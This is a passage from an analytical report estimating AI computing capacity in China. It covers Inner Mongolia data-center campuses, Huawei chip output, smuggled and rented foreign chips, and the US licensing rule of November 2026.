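Huawei's campus will probably continue to have far less computing capacity than Colossus 2. Building 6, the only new AI hall under construction there in August 2026, can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, mainly because earlier buildings took about two years, and projects that the campus will then have 351 megawatts of power and 141,000 H100-equivalents. The building would add 62 percent to the campus's power but only 36 percent to its computing capacity, because Epoch AI estimates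 that each new chip has about half the peak speed of an H100. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year earlier, so Huawei's campus would have about 8 percent as much capacity. According to one report, the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Huawei hasn't confirmed the expansion.

### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

VNET's campus, VNET Bayin, is probably larger. Builders began clearing the land in late March 2024. By February 2025 five buildings were going up, with chillers in place but no finished roofs. Epoch AI counts one building as operational from July 2025, two more from November and another from December. The four buildings together have an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 123,000 H100s, about 50% more capacity than Huawei's campus.

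The evidence that these buildings are running is weaker than at Horinger. Each opening date is the structure's completion date plus three months to install the servers. Epoch AI describes the four buildings as operational in an image from March 2026, but it doesn't mention moving fans or vapor.

Building 2 at Horinger shows how far off a three-month rule can be. Its structure was complete on June 7, 2026, though construction equipment still stood around it, so the rule would predict that it was running by early September. A public disclosure implies that it wasn't yet operating that month, and Epoch AI now expects it to open in late December. If VNET's buildings were equally slow, they opened in late 2025 and early 2026 and would still be open today. How full they are is less certain, and Epoch AI describes no reduction for empty racks at VNET's campus. Applying the 76 percent occupancy it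 uses at Horinger would lower the estimate to about 93,000 H100-equivalents.

Ulanqab's official figures are another check on Epoch AI's estimate for the campus, which is 243,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly 120,000 in 16-bit. The city's official total was 165,000 petaflops in mid-2026, probably also in 16-bit. On these figures, VNET's four buildings would have nearly three quarters of the computing power in a city where Alibaba and Huawei also have machines.

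The campus's share of the city's electricity looks much smaller. AI data centers' average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the campus would draw about 130 to 180 megawatts, around a fifth of what Ulanqab's computers appear to use. For both shares to be right, nearly all the other computers in the city would have to be ordinary servers or old AI chips. More likely, VNET's halls hold fewer chips than the estimate assumes, the city's total leaves some chips out, or both. Huawei's campus doesn't have this discrepancy. With two buildings running in June, it would have had roughly 40,000 of Horinger's 150,000 petaflops.

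In May 2026, one of four more buildings in the western part of VNET's campus had all its chillers and needed only a roof. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, nearly three times the projected size of Huawei's campus and a fifth of what Colossus 2 should have by then. That date could easily slip, because the western buildings are taking about two years from land clearing to operation, compared with roughly one year for the eastern ones.

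The images don't identify the user, so Epoch AI's link to ByteDance remains speculative.

### How much the estimates can bear

The stated error is a factor of 1.4, which gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts for Horinger's estimated 170, and about one estimate in five should be further off than that. The range for computing capacity is wider still. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the top of it equals the campus's projected size in 2028. Anywhere in that interval, the campus is a serious AI site but much smaller than Colossus 2, since even 141,000 H100-equivalents would be only 13 percent of Colossus 2's total. The estimates are too imprecise to show which of two Chinese campuses is slightly larger.

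The error may also be larger in China than in the United States, where Epoch AI can often compare several kinds of evidence. It had six estimates, between 139 and 190 megawatts, for each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. For VNET's campus, it relied on satellite images, its own cooling model and general information about chips.

The occupancy rate is a less visible weakness. The 76 percent is an official average for a zone where telecom operators and state banks also have halls, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. The campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if its three working buildings were completely full, and 53,000 if they were half full. Because the Horinger chip count relies on this official average, it can't independently confirm the other official figures.

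A mistake about the chips could matter more than any error in reading the images. If the same 170 megawatts powered the chips used at Colossus 2, the campus would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Those chips are unlikely at Horinger, because Huawei owns the campus and makes its own. The chip type at VNET's campus is much less certain, because it depends partly on the tenant.

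Epoch AI estimates the cost of each campus by multiplying its estimated power by the same rate per megawatt it uses for every data center, so the dollar figures add no further evidence. About two thirds of that rate is for servers and networks. The estimates probably overstate what Chinese companies pay for buildings, since Tan and colleagues found that Envision had delivered the first phase of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab at a fifth of American costs.

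### Halls with little visible cooling

Dense rooftop cooling is strong evidence that a hall can house AI chips, but sparse cooling is weaker evidence that it can't. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. For now, an analyst who relied only on visible cooling would miss such designs, though Epoch AI expects them to become less practical as chips use more power.

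Analysts can also misidentify the equipment they see. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the outdoor units for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat with the same fans.

Such mistakes are more likely in Inner Mongolia because of its climate. Tan and colleagues report that the Galaxy campus uses a cooling design common in the region, in which air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop and there is no central chiller plant. Some equipment should still be visible outside because the heat has to leave the building, but someone expecting the rows of chillers typical of a Texas campus could underestimate the site. A cooling tower also removes more heat in cool, dry air, so the same number of fans may support more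 computers in Ulanqab than in Memphis.

### Training, serving and users

Cooling density is therefore strong evidence of whether a site holds AI chips but, like power density, reveals little about whether the chips are used to train models or serve them.

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, a maker of programming tools, but an analyst who saw only the roof might conclude that one company was using its million H100-equivalents for a single training run. Huawei's campus could likewise have many users. Its working AI halls are also in separate zones, with about 62,000 H100-equivalents in the South and 19,000 in the West, and the images don't show whether a fast network connects them.

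In satellite images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations sometimes show where the rows of racks will stand, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This could improve the estimate of how many racks a hall will hold, but not of what its owner will put in them.

Thermal images are the more promising addition. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, enough to tell one large building from another. An analyst could use it to check whether Huawei's North zone is really cool and whether VNET's halls give off as much heat as 221 megawatts of computers should. Repeated images might also hint at whether a site is training AI models or serving them to users. Demand for serving rises and falls with users' waking hours, while a training run draws fairly steady power for weeks. But a company can fill the quiet hours of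 a serving site with other jobs, so steady heat would be only weak evidence of training.

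## Planning documents and reports of AI campuses in the west

Satellites can detect cooling equipment and heat only after a company has built something. Planning documents and press reports can reveal a project a year or more earlier, sometimes with the number and make of its chips, but they describe plans. Since 2025 they have described western AI campuses far larger than anything in the program's founding documents, including three of about a gigawatt or more.

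One announcement can cover four stages of a campus's construction and use. Planned capacity is what the company, or someone who knows its business, says the campus will eventually have. The built part has finished halls with power and cooling, the equipped part has chips in its racks, and the running part has chips doing work. Headlines usually give the planned figure, which is the largest.

### Approvals and tenders in Xinjiang and Qinghai

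In July 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation, based on investment approvals and tenders, of planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two dry regions in the far west that are not among the program's eight hubs. The plans called for 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China, a figure that appears in ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). Ma (2026) notes reports of further plans in both regions, tied to their surplus of renewable power.

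Rack counts and satellite images lack this kind of detail. If the chips were H100s, they would need about 170 megawatts of IT power and have 40 percent more computing capacity than Huawei's Horinger campus has today. One user with all of them in one place could undertake a frontier training effort. But the total covers several centers in two regions, so it doesn't show that anyone planned to put the chips in one place.

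The documents also don't show that anyone obtained the chips. The builders couldn't legally import the ones they wanted, and an applicant for a permit or a loan has reason to name the best equipment available. A tender is somewhat better evidence than an approval, because the buyer has at least begun to look for a supplier.

Other project records are much vaguer. World Construction Network's summary of one, for an "Ulanqab Intelligent Computing Center", lists 97,000 square meters of data rooms and 22,000 new racks, with completion expected by the end of 2027. It doesn't specify the chips or the user, so the description could fit either an ordinary storage site or one of the largest AI campuses in the world. The center's IT power would be 55 megawatts at the national standard of 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 264 megawatts at the 12 kilowatts in ByteDance's Datong blueprint, and 880 megawatts at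 the 40 kilowatts of a rack of H100 servers.

### Three campuses of a gigawatt or more

The table separates the stages for the three largest named projects.

| Campus | Planned | Built | Equipped | Running | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1 GW | Unclear | No chips reported | Part by late 2027 or early 2028 | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg |
| Z.AI, north or northwest China | About 1 GW | Construction reportedly complete | At least 10,000 chips | Part | Unnamed people, mainly through Bloomberg |
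| Envision's Galaxy Campus, Ulanqab | 2 GW | First phase, 120 MW | No count published | Opened August 6, 2026 | The company, and SemiAnalysis for the first phase |

None of the three developers has published a count of installed chips. The only such count in the table, for Z.AI, comes from press reports.

### DeepSeek's planned campus

Bloomberg reported on July 30, 2026 that DeepSeek was planning a data center of about 1 gigawatt in Ulanqab. According to ServerNews' summary, the company wants to build its own site while continuing to rent capacity from others.

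Reports differ on how far the project has gone. On August 8, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) cited several sources who said that DeepSeek and the city were in talks but had not committed to a mega data center. DeepSeek was leasing a limited amount of equipment from local providers. A month later, a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star described the company as already "erecting" a giant data center. DeepSeek may have committed in the meantime, or one of the accounts may be loosely worded. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that DeepSeek has never acknowledged the project.

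The job advertisement for an engineer in Ulanqab, which Chinese analysts took as a hint of a new data center, doesn't prove there is one. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes the post as senior operations and maintenance engineer, which a company that leases machines in the city might also need.

In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was preparing a large order of Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) both put the order at at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. The Next Web, also citing Bloomberg, says that the number and model are undisclosed and that it isn't known whether DeepSeek has signed a contract, so the 160,000 figure is a reported intention.

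It is still specific enough to work with. Huawei's Building 6 at Horinger provides a rate for the power each chip needs. Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 megawatts, and it can reportedly hold 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 series. If Epoch AI assumes 76 percent occupancy there, as it does for the neighboring halls, 76,000 chips would share that power, or about 1.8 kilowatts each. Each chip has about half the peak speed of an H100. For DeepSeek's order, using unrounded rates, this gives:

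- Power: 160,000 chips × 1.78 kilowatts ≈ 285 megawatts
- Computing capacity: 160,000 chips × 0.505 ≈ 81,000 H100-equivalents

The result depends on the guess about occupancy, and the 950DT may draw more or less power than the version Huawei installs in Building 6. But even a large error would leave most of the site empty. The chips would use less than 30 percent of the site's power if the full gigawatt is for IT equipment, or about a third if it also covers cooling. They would give DeepSeek as much computing capacity as Huawei's Horinger campus has now, and about 7 percent of what Colossus 2 has.

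凤凰网 describes the order as only part of the site's eventual computing power, so more chips could follow. A gigawatt of IT power would run about 560,000 of the same chips, equal to some 284,000 H100s, or a quarter of Colossus 2's present capacity. 凤凰网 reports that the first 160,000 could take more than a year to deliver because Huawei's output is limited.

Money is another constraint. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its latest funding round, according to ServerNews. At ChinaTalk's estimate of $6.6 billion for a 400-megawatt site with Huawei systems, 285 megawatts would cost about $4.7 billion and the full gigawatt $16.5 billion. The Next Web doesn't consider money an immediate constraint, which seems right for the first order. DeepSeek would need to raise much more for the whole campus, and the stock-market listing it is preparing could help.

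The people who described the order said that DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models and didn't currently intend to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. DeepSeek could later decide to train on the same chips. For now, the best available evidence suggests that the best-known gigawatt project in Ulanqab is meant for running AI models.

DeepSeek might also train models somewhere it hasn't announced. ServerNews reports that the US administration believes the company used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are not officially sold in China, at a data center in Inner Mongolia. If so, an analyst who watched only the planned campus would miss that site.

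### Z.AI's gigawatt

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, is a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong that makes the GLM family of models. On July 21, 2026, several outlets reported that it had finished a data center of about 1 gigawatt for Chinese chips only. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) and TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) add that part of the data center was running. The number of articles is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, since most of them seem to repeat one Bloomberg report. 凤凰网's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) attributes the details to a person familiar with the matter.

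"Finished" probably refers to the buildings and their power supply. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) reports that the site had at least 10,000 chips. At DeepSeek's rate of 1.8 kilowatts a chip, 10,000 would use 18 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the planned capacity. The number could be several times higher, since 10,000 is a minimum and Z.AI has several groups of more than 10,000 chips each, though not necessarily all at this site. Five such groups in one place would need only about 90 megawatts.

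Z.AI's finances also make a gigawatt of fully equipped data halls unlikely. The company has raised billions of dollars in Hong Kong, and its annual recurring revenue could reach $1 billion. Based on ChinaTalk's cost estimates, a gigawatt of halls would cost about $6 billion, and the Huawei systems to fill them would cost another $10.5 billion. A landlord or local government could have paid for the halls, but the Huawei systems would still be a very large purchase.

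Z.AI also stood to gain from the reports, because a listed company benefits from a large figure that outsiders can't easily check. Its shares rose 37 percent that day, according to *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026). The rise doesn't show that the company planted the story. Some of it may be due to Z.AI's newly completed purchase of XCore Sigma, a firm whose software helps models run on different makes of chip.

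Z.AI's site is nevertheless a better candidate for training than DeepSeek's. Bloomberg's source said the center would help Z.AI develop GLM, and an unnamed person cited in 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购* said it would provide computing for large-scale training. 中财网 mentions both developing and deploying models. It is reasonable to believe that Z.AI intends to train there, but also to doubt that it has enough chips to train a model near the best in the world.

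### Envision's Galaxy Campus

Envision's campus is the only one of the three that its owner has described publicly. The company says the campus has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, 120,000 square meters of floor space, room for 1 million AI chips working in parallel, and at least 1 million petaflops. Envision calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility.

The figure of one million chips refers to the planned campus. At about 1.8 kilowatts each, the chips would need 1.8 gigawatts of IT power, close to Envision's full figure of 2 gigawatts. The 120-megawatt first phase that Tan and colleagues describe would hold about 67,000 such chips, or 7 percent of a million. That phase is smaller than VNET's campus in the same city, which Epoch AI estimates at 221 megawatts. The planned size is also uncertain, since Tan and colleagues put it at up to 800 megawatts, less than half of Envision's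 figure.

The petaflop claim makes sense on the same reading. A million petaflops from a million chips is one petaflop per chip, which is roughly what an Ascend 950 can do in 8-bit arithmetic. The campus would then equal about 500,000 H100s in computing power if Envision ever filled it.

City figures from after the opening suggest that Envision is far from that. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) puts Ulanqab's capacity at 190,000 petaflops in late October, compared with 165,000 in mid-2026. The total for all the city's data centers rose by 25,000 petaflops over a period that included the opening. If the city counts in 16-bit arithmetic, a full first phase of Ascend 950s would have added about 34,000 by itself. Either the halls were not yet full of such chips or the official count was out of date.

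Sources disagree about what the campus is for. Envision advertises a "token factory", which means serving AI models. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the wind farms and dedicated power lines were needed for synchronous training on up to a million chips. Envision is the better source on what it is selling, but as the landlord it won't decide how its tenants use their machines. Two internet companies are expected to share the site, so a single training run on a million chips there is very unlikely.

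### The 12.5 gigawatts promised in Ulanqab

Wired puts the total capacity promised in Ulanqab at 12.5 gigawatts, half of all the data-center capacity that SemiAnalysis counts in China today. The city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua. At that rate, all the data centers in Ulanqab together would draw an average of about 1 gigawatt in 2026, including cooling, which is about as much as a single gigawatt campus would draw at full load.

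AI chips account for only part of that. If the city's 190,000 petaflops are 16-bit and its chips use as much power per petaflop as Epoch AI assumes for those at VNET's campus, they would draw about 0.34 gigawatts at full load, less than 3 percent of the promised 12.5 gigawatts. The estimate is rough, but even if the true figure were twice as high, AI chips would use less than 6 percent of that capacity.

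Local energy plans also fall short of the promises. Chen Zhigang, an official at Ulanqab's development and reform commission, said the area around the city's new zero-carbon industrial park had room for about 10 gigawatts of wind and solar power, which would generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Chen considered this enough to cover future growth in demand. Adding this year's expected use brings the total to 39 billion. Data centers with 12.5 gigawatts of capacity, running at 70 percent on average, would use about 77 billion. The grid could supply more, but judging by Chen's figures, the city seems to be preparing for roughly half of what companies have promised.

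Some of the plans also extend years into the future. VNET's campus is part of a 10-gigawatt company plan that runs until 2036, according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, and by October 2026 its high-tech zone alone had 109.

The unbuilt campuses may still be real projects. Construction in China usually takes 6 to 12 months, and Caixin Global reports that a company can deliver a modular AI data center in Ulanqab in 100 days. DeepSeek could start building in early 2027 and still open part of its campus on time. An empty field today is therefore only weak evidence against a project due in late 2027, though if the field is still empty by then, that would be strong evidence of delay.

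Reports that a campus is already running also need checking. Xinhua reports that the first phase of VNET's planned 73-hectare computing cluster in Ulanqab has operated since October 2024. At the campus Epoch AI tracks, images from February 2025 show five buildings without finished roofs. The company may have meant an older site nearby, but an analyst who applied the October date to the new campus would have counted chips in buildings that couldn't yet hold them.

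### A hub address and a gigawatt figure

Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centers, told Caixin that groups of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips had moved inland to places like Ulanqab. The baseline for the city now has to include very large AI sites, so a reader can no longer assume that a large new campus there holds ordinary servers and disks just because it is in a hub.

Wang also said that training was moving west for cheap energy while AI serving moved east to be near users. DeepSeek's reported plan and Envision's advertising both conflict with that pattern, so a western address is weak evidence of training. The pattern is also a poor guide to Ulanqab in particular, because Ulanqab's connection to Beijing is fast enough for serving.

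Demand for AI serving is also large enough to explain big campuses by itself. 凤凰网 reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers two days later to keep enough computing power for existing customers. Any developer in that position would want hundreds of megawatts, whether or not it was also preparing a larger training run. A gigawatt announcement therefore barely helps to distinguish training from serving, though it does make ordinary cloud and storage much less likely as a site's main use. The number of chips that one developer has received is much better evidence, and for DeepSeek's campus that number may still be zero.

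## Chip supply and computing rented abroad

A site's buildings and power supply limit its computing capacity, but in China the supply of AI chips usually sets a lower limit. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The company's next AI hall at Horinger implies about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the whole year's output would need roughly 2.7 gigawatts. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 gigawatts of Chinese data centers with delivery dates. Huawei would need more than seven years at its 2026 pace to fill all of that space, though ordinary servers and foreign chips will fill part of it.

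### Huawei's output and its limits

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce computing power equal to 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its newest model does about a seventh as many calculations per second as Nvidia's B300.

In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. At Epoch AI's ratio of 6.75 Ascend 950s to one B300, that is 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend chips. The Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, which supports the higher estimate, though companies' expectations tend to be optimistic.

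The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Processors are less of a problem. An older forecast, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, projected that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have more than enough capacity to make them. Huawei has drawn on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Chinese companies built up before US restrictions took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggled HBM and Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, which is only beginning to produce it in volume.

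This shortage has already changed what Huawei makes. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips is uncertain, but it gives a good idea of the proportions.

| Chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

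Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of AI serving in which a model reads the user's prompt. Half of Huawei's output this year is therefore poorly suited to training, and a hall full of its new chips is more likely to be used for serving models than one would infer from the chip count alone. The 950DT is better for training but much scarcer. The 160,000 that DeepSeek reportedly wants would be half of this year's production.

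Memory will probably remain the main limit on chip supply for another two years. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. By then the weaker performance of each chip will matter more, because US controls keep SMIC from buying the machines that print the densest circuits. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than Nvidia makes now.

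### Large models trained on Chinese chips

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek's next model, V4, is a less clear case. The company said in April 2026 that it had optimized V4 for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens while all the chips work in step. Much of post-training, which comes later, consists of running the model many times and scoring its answers, which separate groups of chips can do independently.

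In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current user traffic and much of its post-training, but this does not show that V4's pre-training ran on them.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, has gone further. It trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the total number of calculations:

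6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

Meituan said its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800. Cunningham infers they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar, and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The estimate assumes the chips achieved 30 percent of their peak speed, the rate Huawei reported for an earlier run on 6,000 chips. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took, what speed it achieved or how often machines failed.

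LongCat shows that Chinese chips can support a very large pre-training run, though it performs below the leading models and so isn't a frontier training effort. A 910B has roughly half the computing power of a 910C, so 50,000 of them equal about 19,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what Huawei's Horinger campus has now. They would need perhaps 40 megawatts, so an analyst looking for such a run would have to consider halls far smaller than the gigawatt campuses that get most of the press coverage.

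Cunningham also estimates what it would take to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Huawei's newer chips. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat. On that assumption, training K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations.

| Cluster | Time for a K3-scale pre-training run |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 90 days |
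| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days |

The final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing power, because the developer also has to test designs and train smaller versions. Cunningham therefore concludes that such a project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. These chips would draw 90 to 180 megawatts, which many campuses in the hubs could supply, and would make up only 3 to 7 percent of Huawei's output in 2026. The national shortage thus limits the number and size of such projects China can support, but it doesn't rule one out.

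H100-equivalents also make Huawei's chips look better for training than they are. A GB300 has about five times the peak speed of a 950DT, but in Cunningham's model it does eight to ten times as much training, because Huawei's systems lose more time to communication and failures. A hall of Ascend chips may therefore do only 50 to 60 percent as much training as a hall of Nvidia chips with the same number of H100-equivalents. For AI serving, the GB300's advantage is only about threefold.

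### The push toward domestic chips

Chinese developers might prefer Nvidia chips for training, but not every data center is allowed to install them. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The draft plan for a national network of AI data centers, with its 80 percent share for Chinese technology, also favors domestic suppliers, as do the electricity subsidies that several western provinces reserve for users of domestic chips.

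These rules directly affect the hubs, where state telecom operators and local governments own many of the buildings. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, according to Cunningham. As long as that is true, a state-funded center in Gansu or Ningxia is less likely to host frontier training than a private one of the same size.

The chips in state-funded centers may also come from several manufacturers. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Different makes use different software and network connections, and Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makes. A center with equal numbers of three makes of chip is, for practical purposes, three smaller centers. Official petaflop totals don't show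 this because they add all the chips together.

### Smuggled, licensed and stockpiled chips

Chinese companies also get foreign chips, legally and illegally. Since January 15, 2026, US officials have reviewed license applications for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so it is much better for training than anything Huawei makes. But a license doesn't guarantee a sale, and Beijing has its own reasons to discourage purchases.

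Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. The lower end is fairly solid, since indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000. Everything above it is an estimate of what investigators missed. The difference between the two ends is 16 times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

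The stockpiles are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that China's stockpile of foreign HBM, more than 10 million stacks, was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. If the chips were 910Cs, the gap between the low and high estimates would be 760,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as Huawei's output this year.

An analyst can't rule out a hidden training effort by subtracting known sites from a national total, because a cluster of 100,000 smuggled H100s could easily fall within the total's margin of error. Owners of smuggled chips also have good reason to conceal the chips' locations, so the estimates don't show how many are in the hubs.

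### Computing rented abroad

The most powerful chips that Chinese companies use may be outside China. US rules stopped Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia chips, and since November 2023 the rules have also restricted sales to Chinese-owned data centers abroad. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this restriction still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. But a Singaporean or Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

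TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad under such arrangements, mostly using chips from the same families as the H100 and the older A100. A data center executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while complying with US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that Chinese developers later began negotiating for Nvidia's newer Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. But customers who rent share capacity and depend on someone else's construction schedule.

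Nobody knows how much computing power China rents abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure includes all the world's rentable American chips except those that US developers use, so it is a maximum rather than a realistic estimate. The lower figure, which is based on press reports, is probably closer to the truth. A simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk gave about 1 million.

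ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips rented abroad would make up more than a third of that total. A colleague reached the same total a day later by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the colleague already knew the first result and ChinaTalk says the second method involves much more guesswork.

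A million H100-equivalents is nearly three times what all of Inner Mongolia reported in August 2026, if the region counts in 16-bit arithmetic. Rented chips are also mostly Nvidia's, so their share of China's training capacity is probably larger than their share of its total computing capacity. This makes it harder to judge Chinese training from the hubs. A developer could have trained its best model in Malaysia and used its halls in Ulanqab only to serve it, so a strong new Chinese model is poor evidence that a hub contains a large training site.

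### National totals and the largest single effort

Comparisons of American and Chinese computing power differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall US advantage at about 9 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the chips installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

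| Source | US advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feith, citing the Institute for Progress | 50 to 100 times | US output and Huawei's output, 2026 |
| Somala and Bye | about 25 times | Nvidia's output and Huawei's output, 2026 |
| Parrack | about 9 times | All AI computing power |
| Rhodium Group | 7 times, or 12 with strict enforcement | Chips in the US and chips available to Chinese companies, 2027 |

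The gap in production is much wider than the gap in available computing power because Chinese companies have obtained many foreign chips. The ratios of about 7 to 12 are more useful for judging what China can train in the next year, while the production figures are better for judging what would happen if foreign supplies stopped.

None of these ratios gives the size of the largest Chinese training effort, which depends on how many chips one user controls. Parrack considers whether China could pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. A tenth of ChinaTalk's total would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Colossus 2. But much of that total is in foreign data centers or scattered among hundreds of Chinese ones, and an order from Beijing wouldn't be enough to pool it.

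### The US licensing rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale. BIS (2026) said it wanted to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its chip controls.

Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's peak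 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the threshold works out as follows:

- One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is fewer than a hundred servers, drawing about 1 megawatt. The rule therefore applies to ordinary AI serving as well as training, and to clusters a hundred times smaller than frontier training would need. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings, because linked data centers count as one. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

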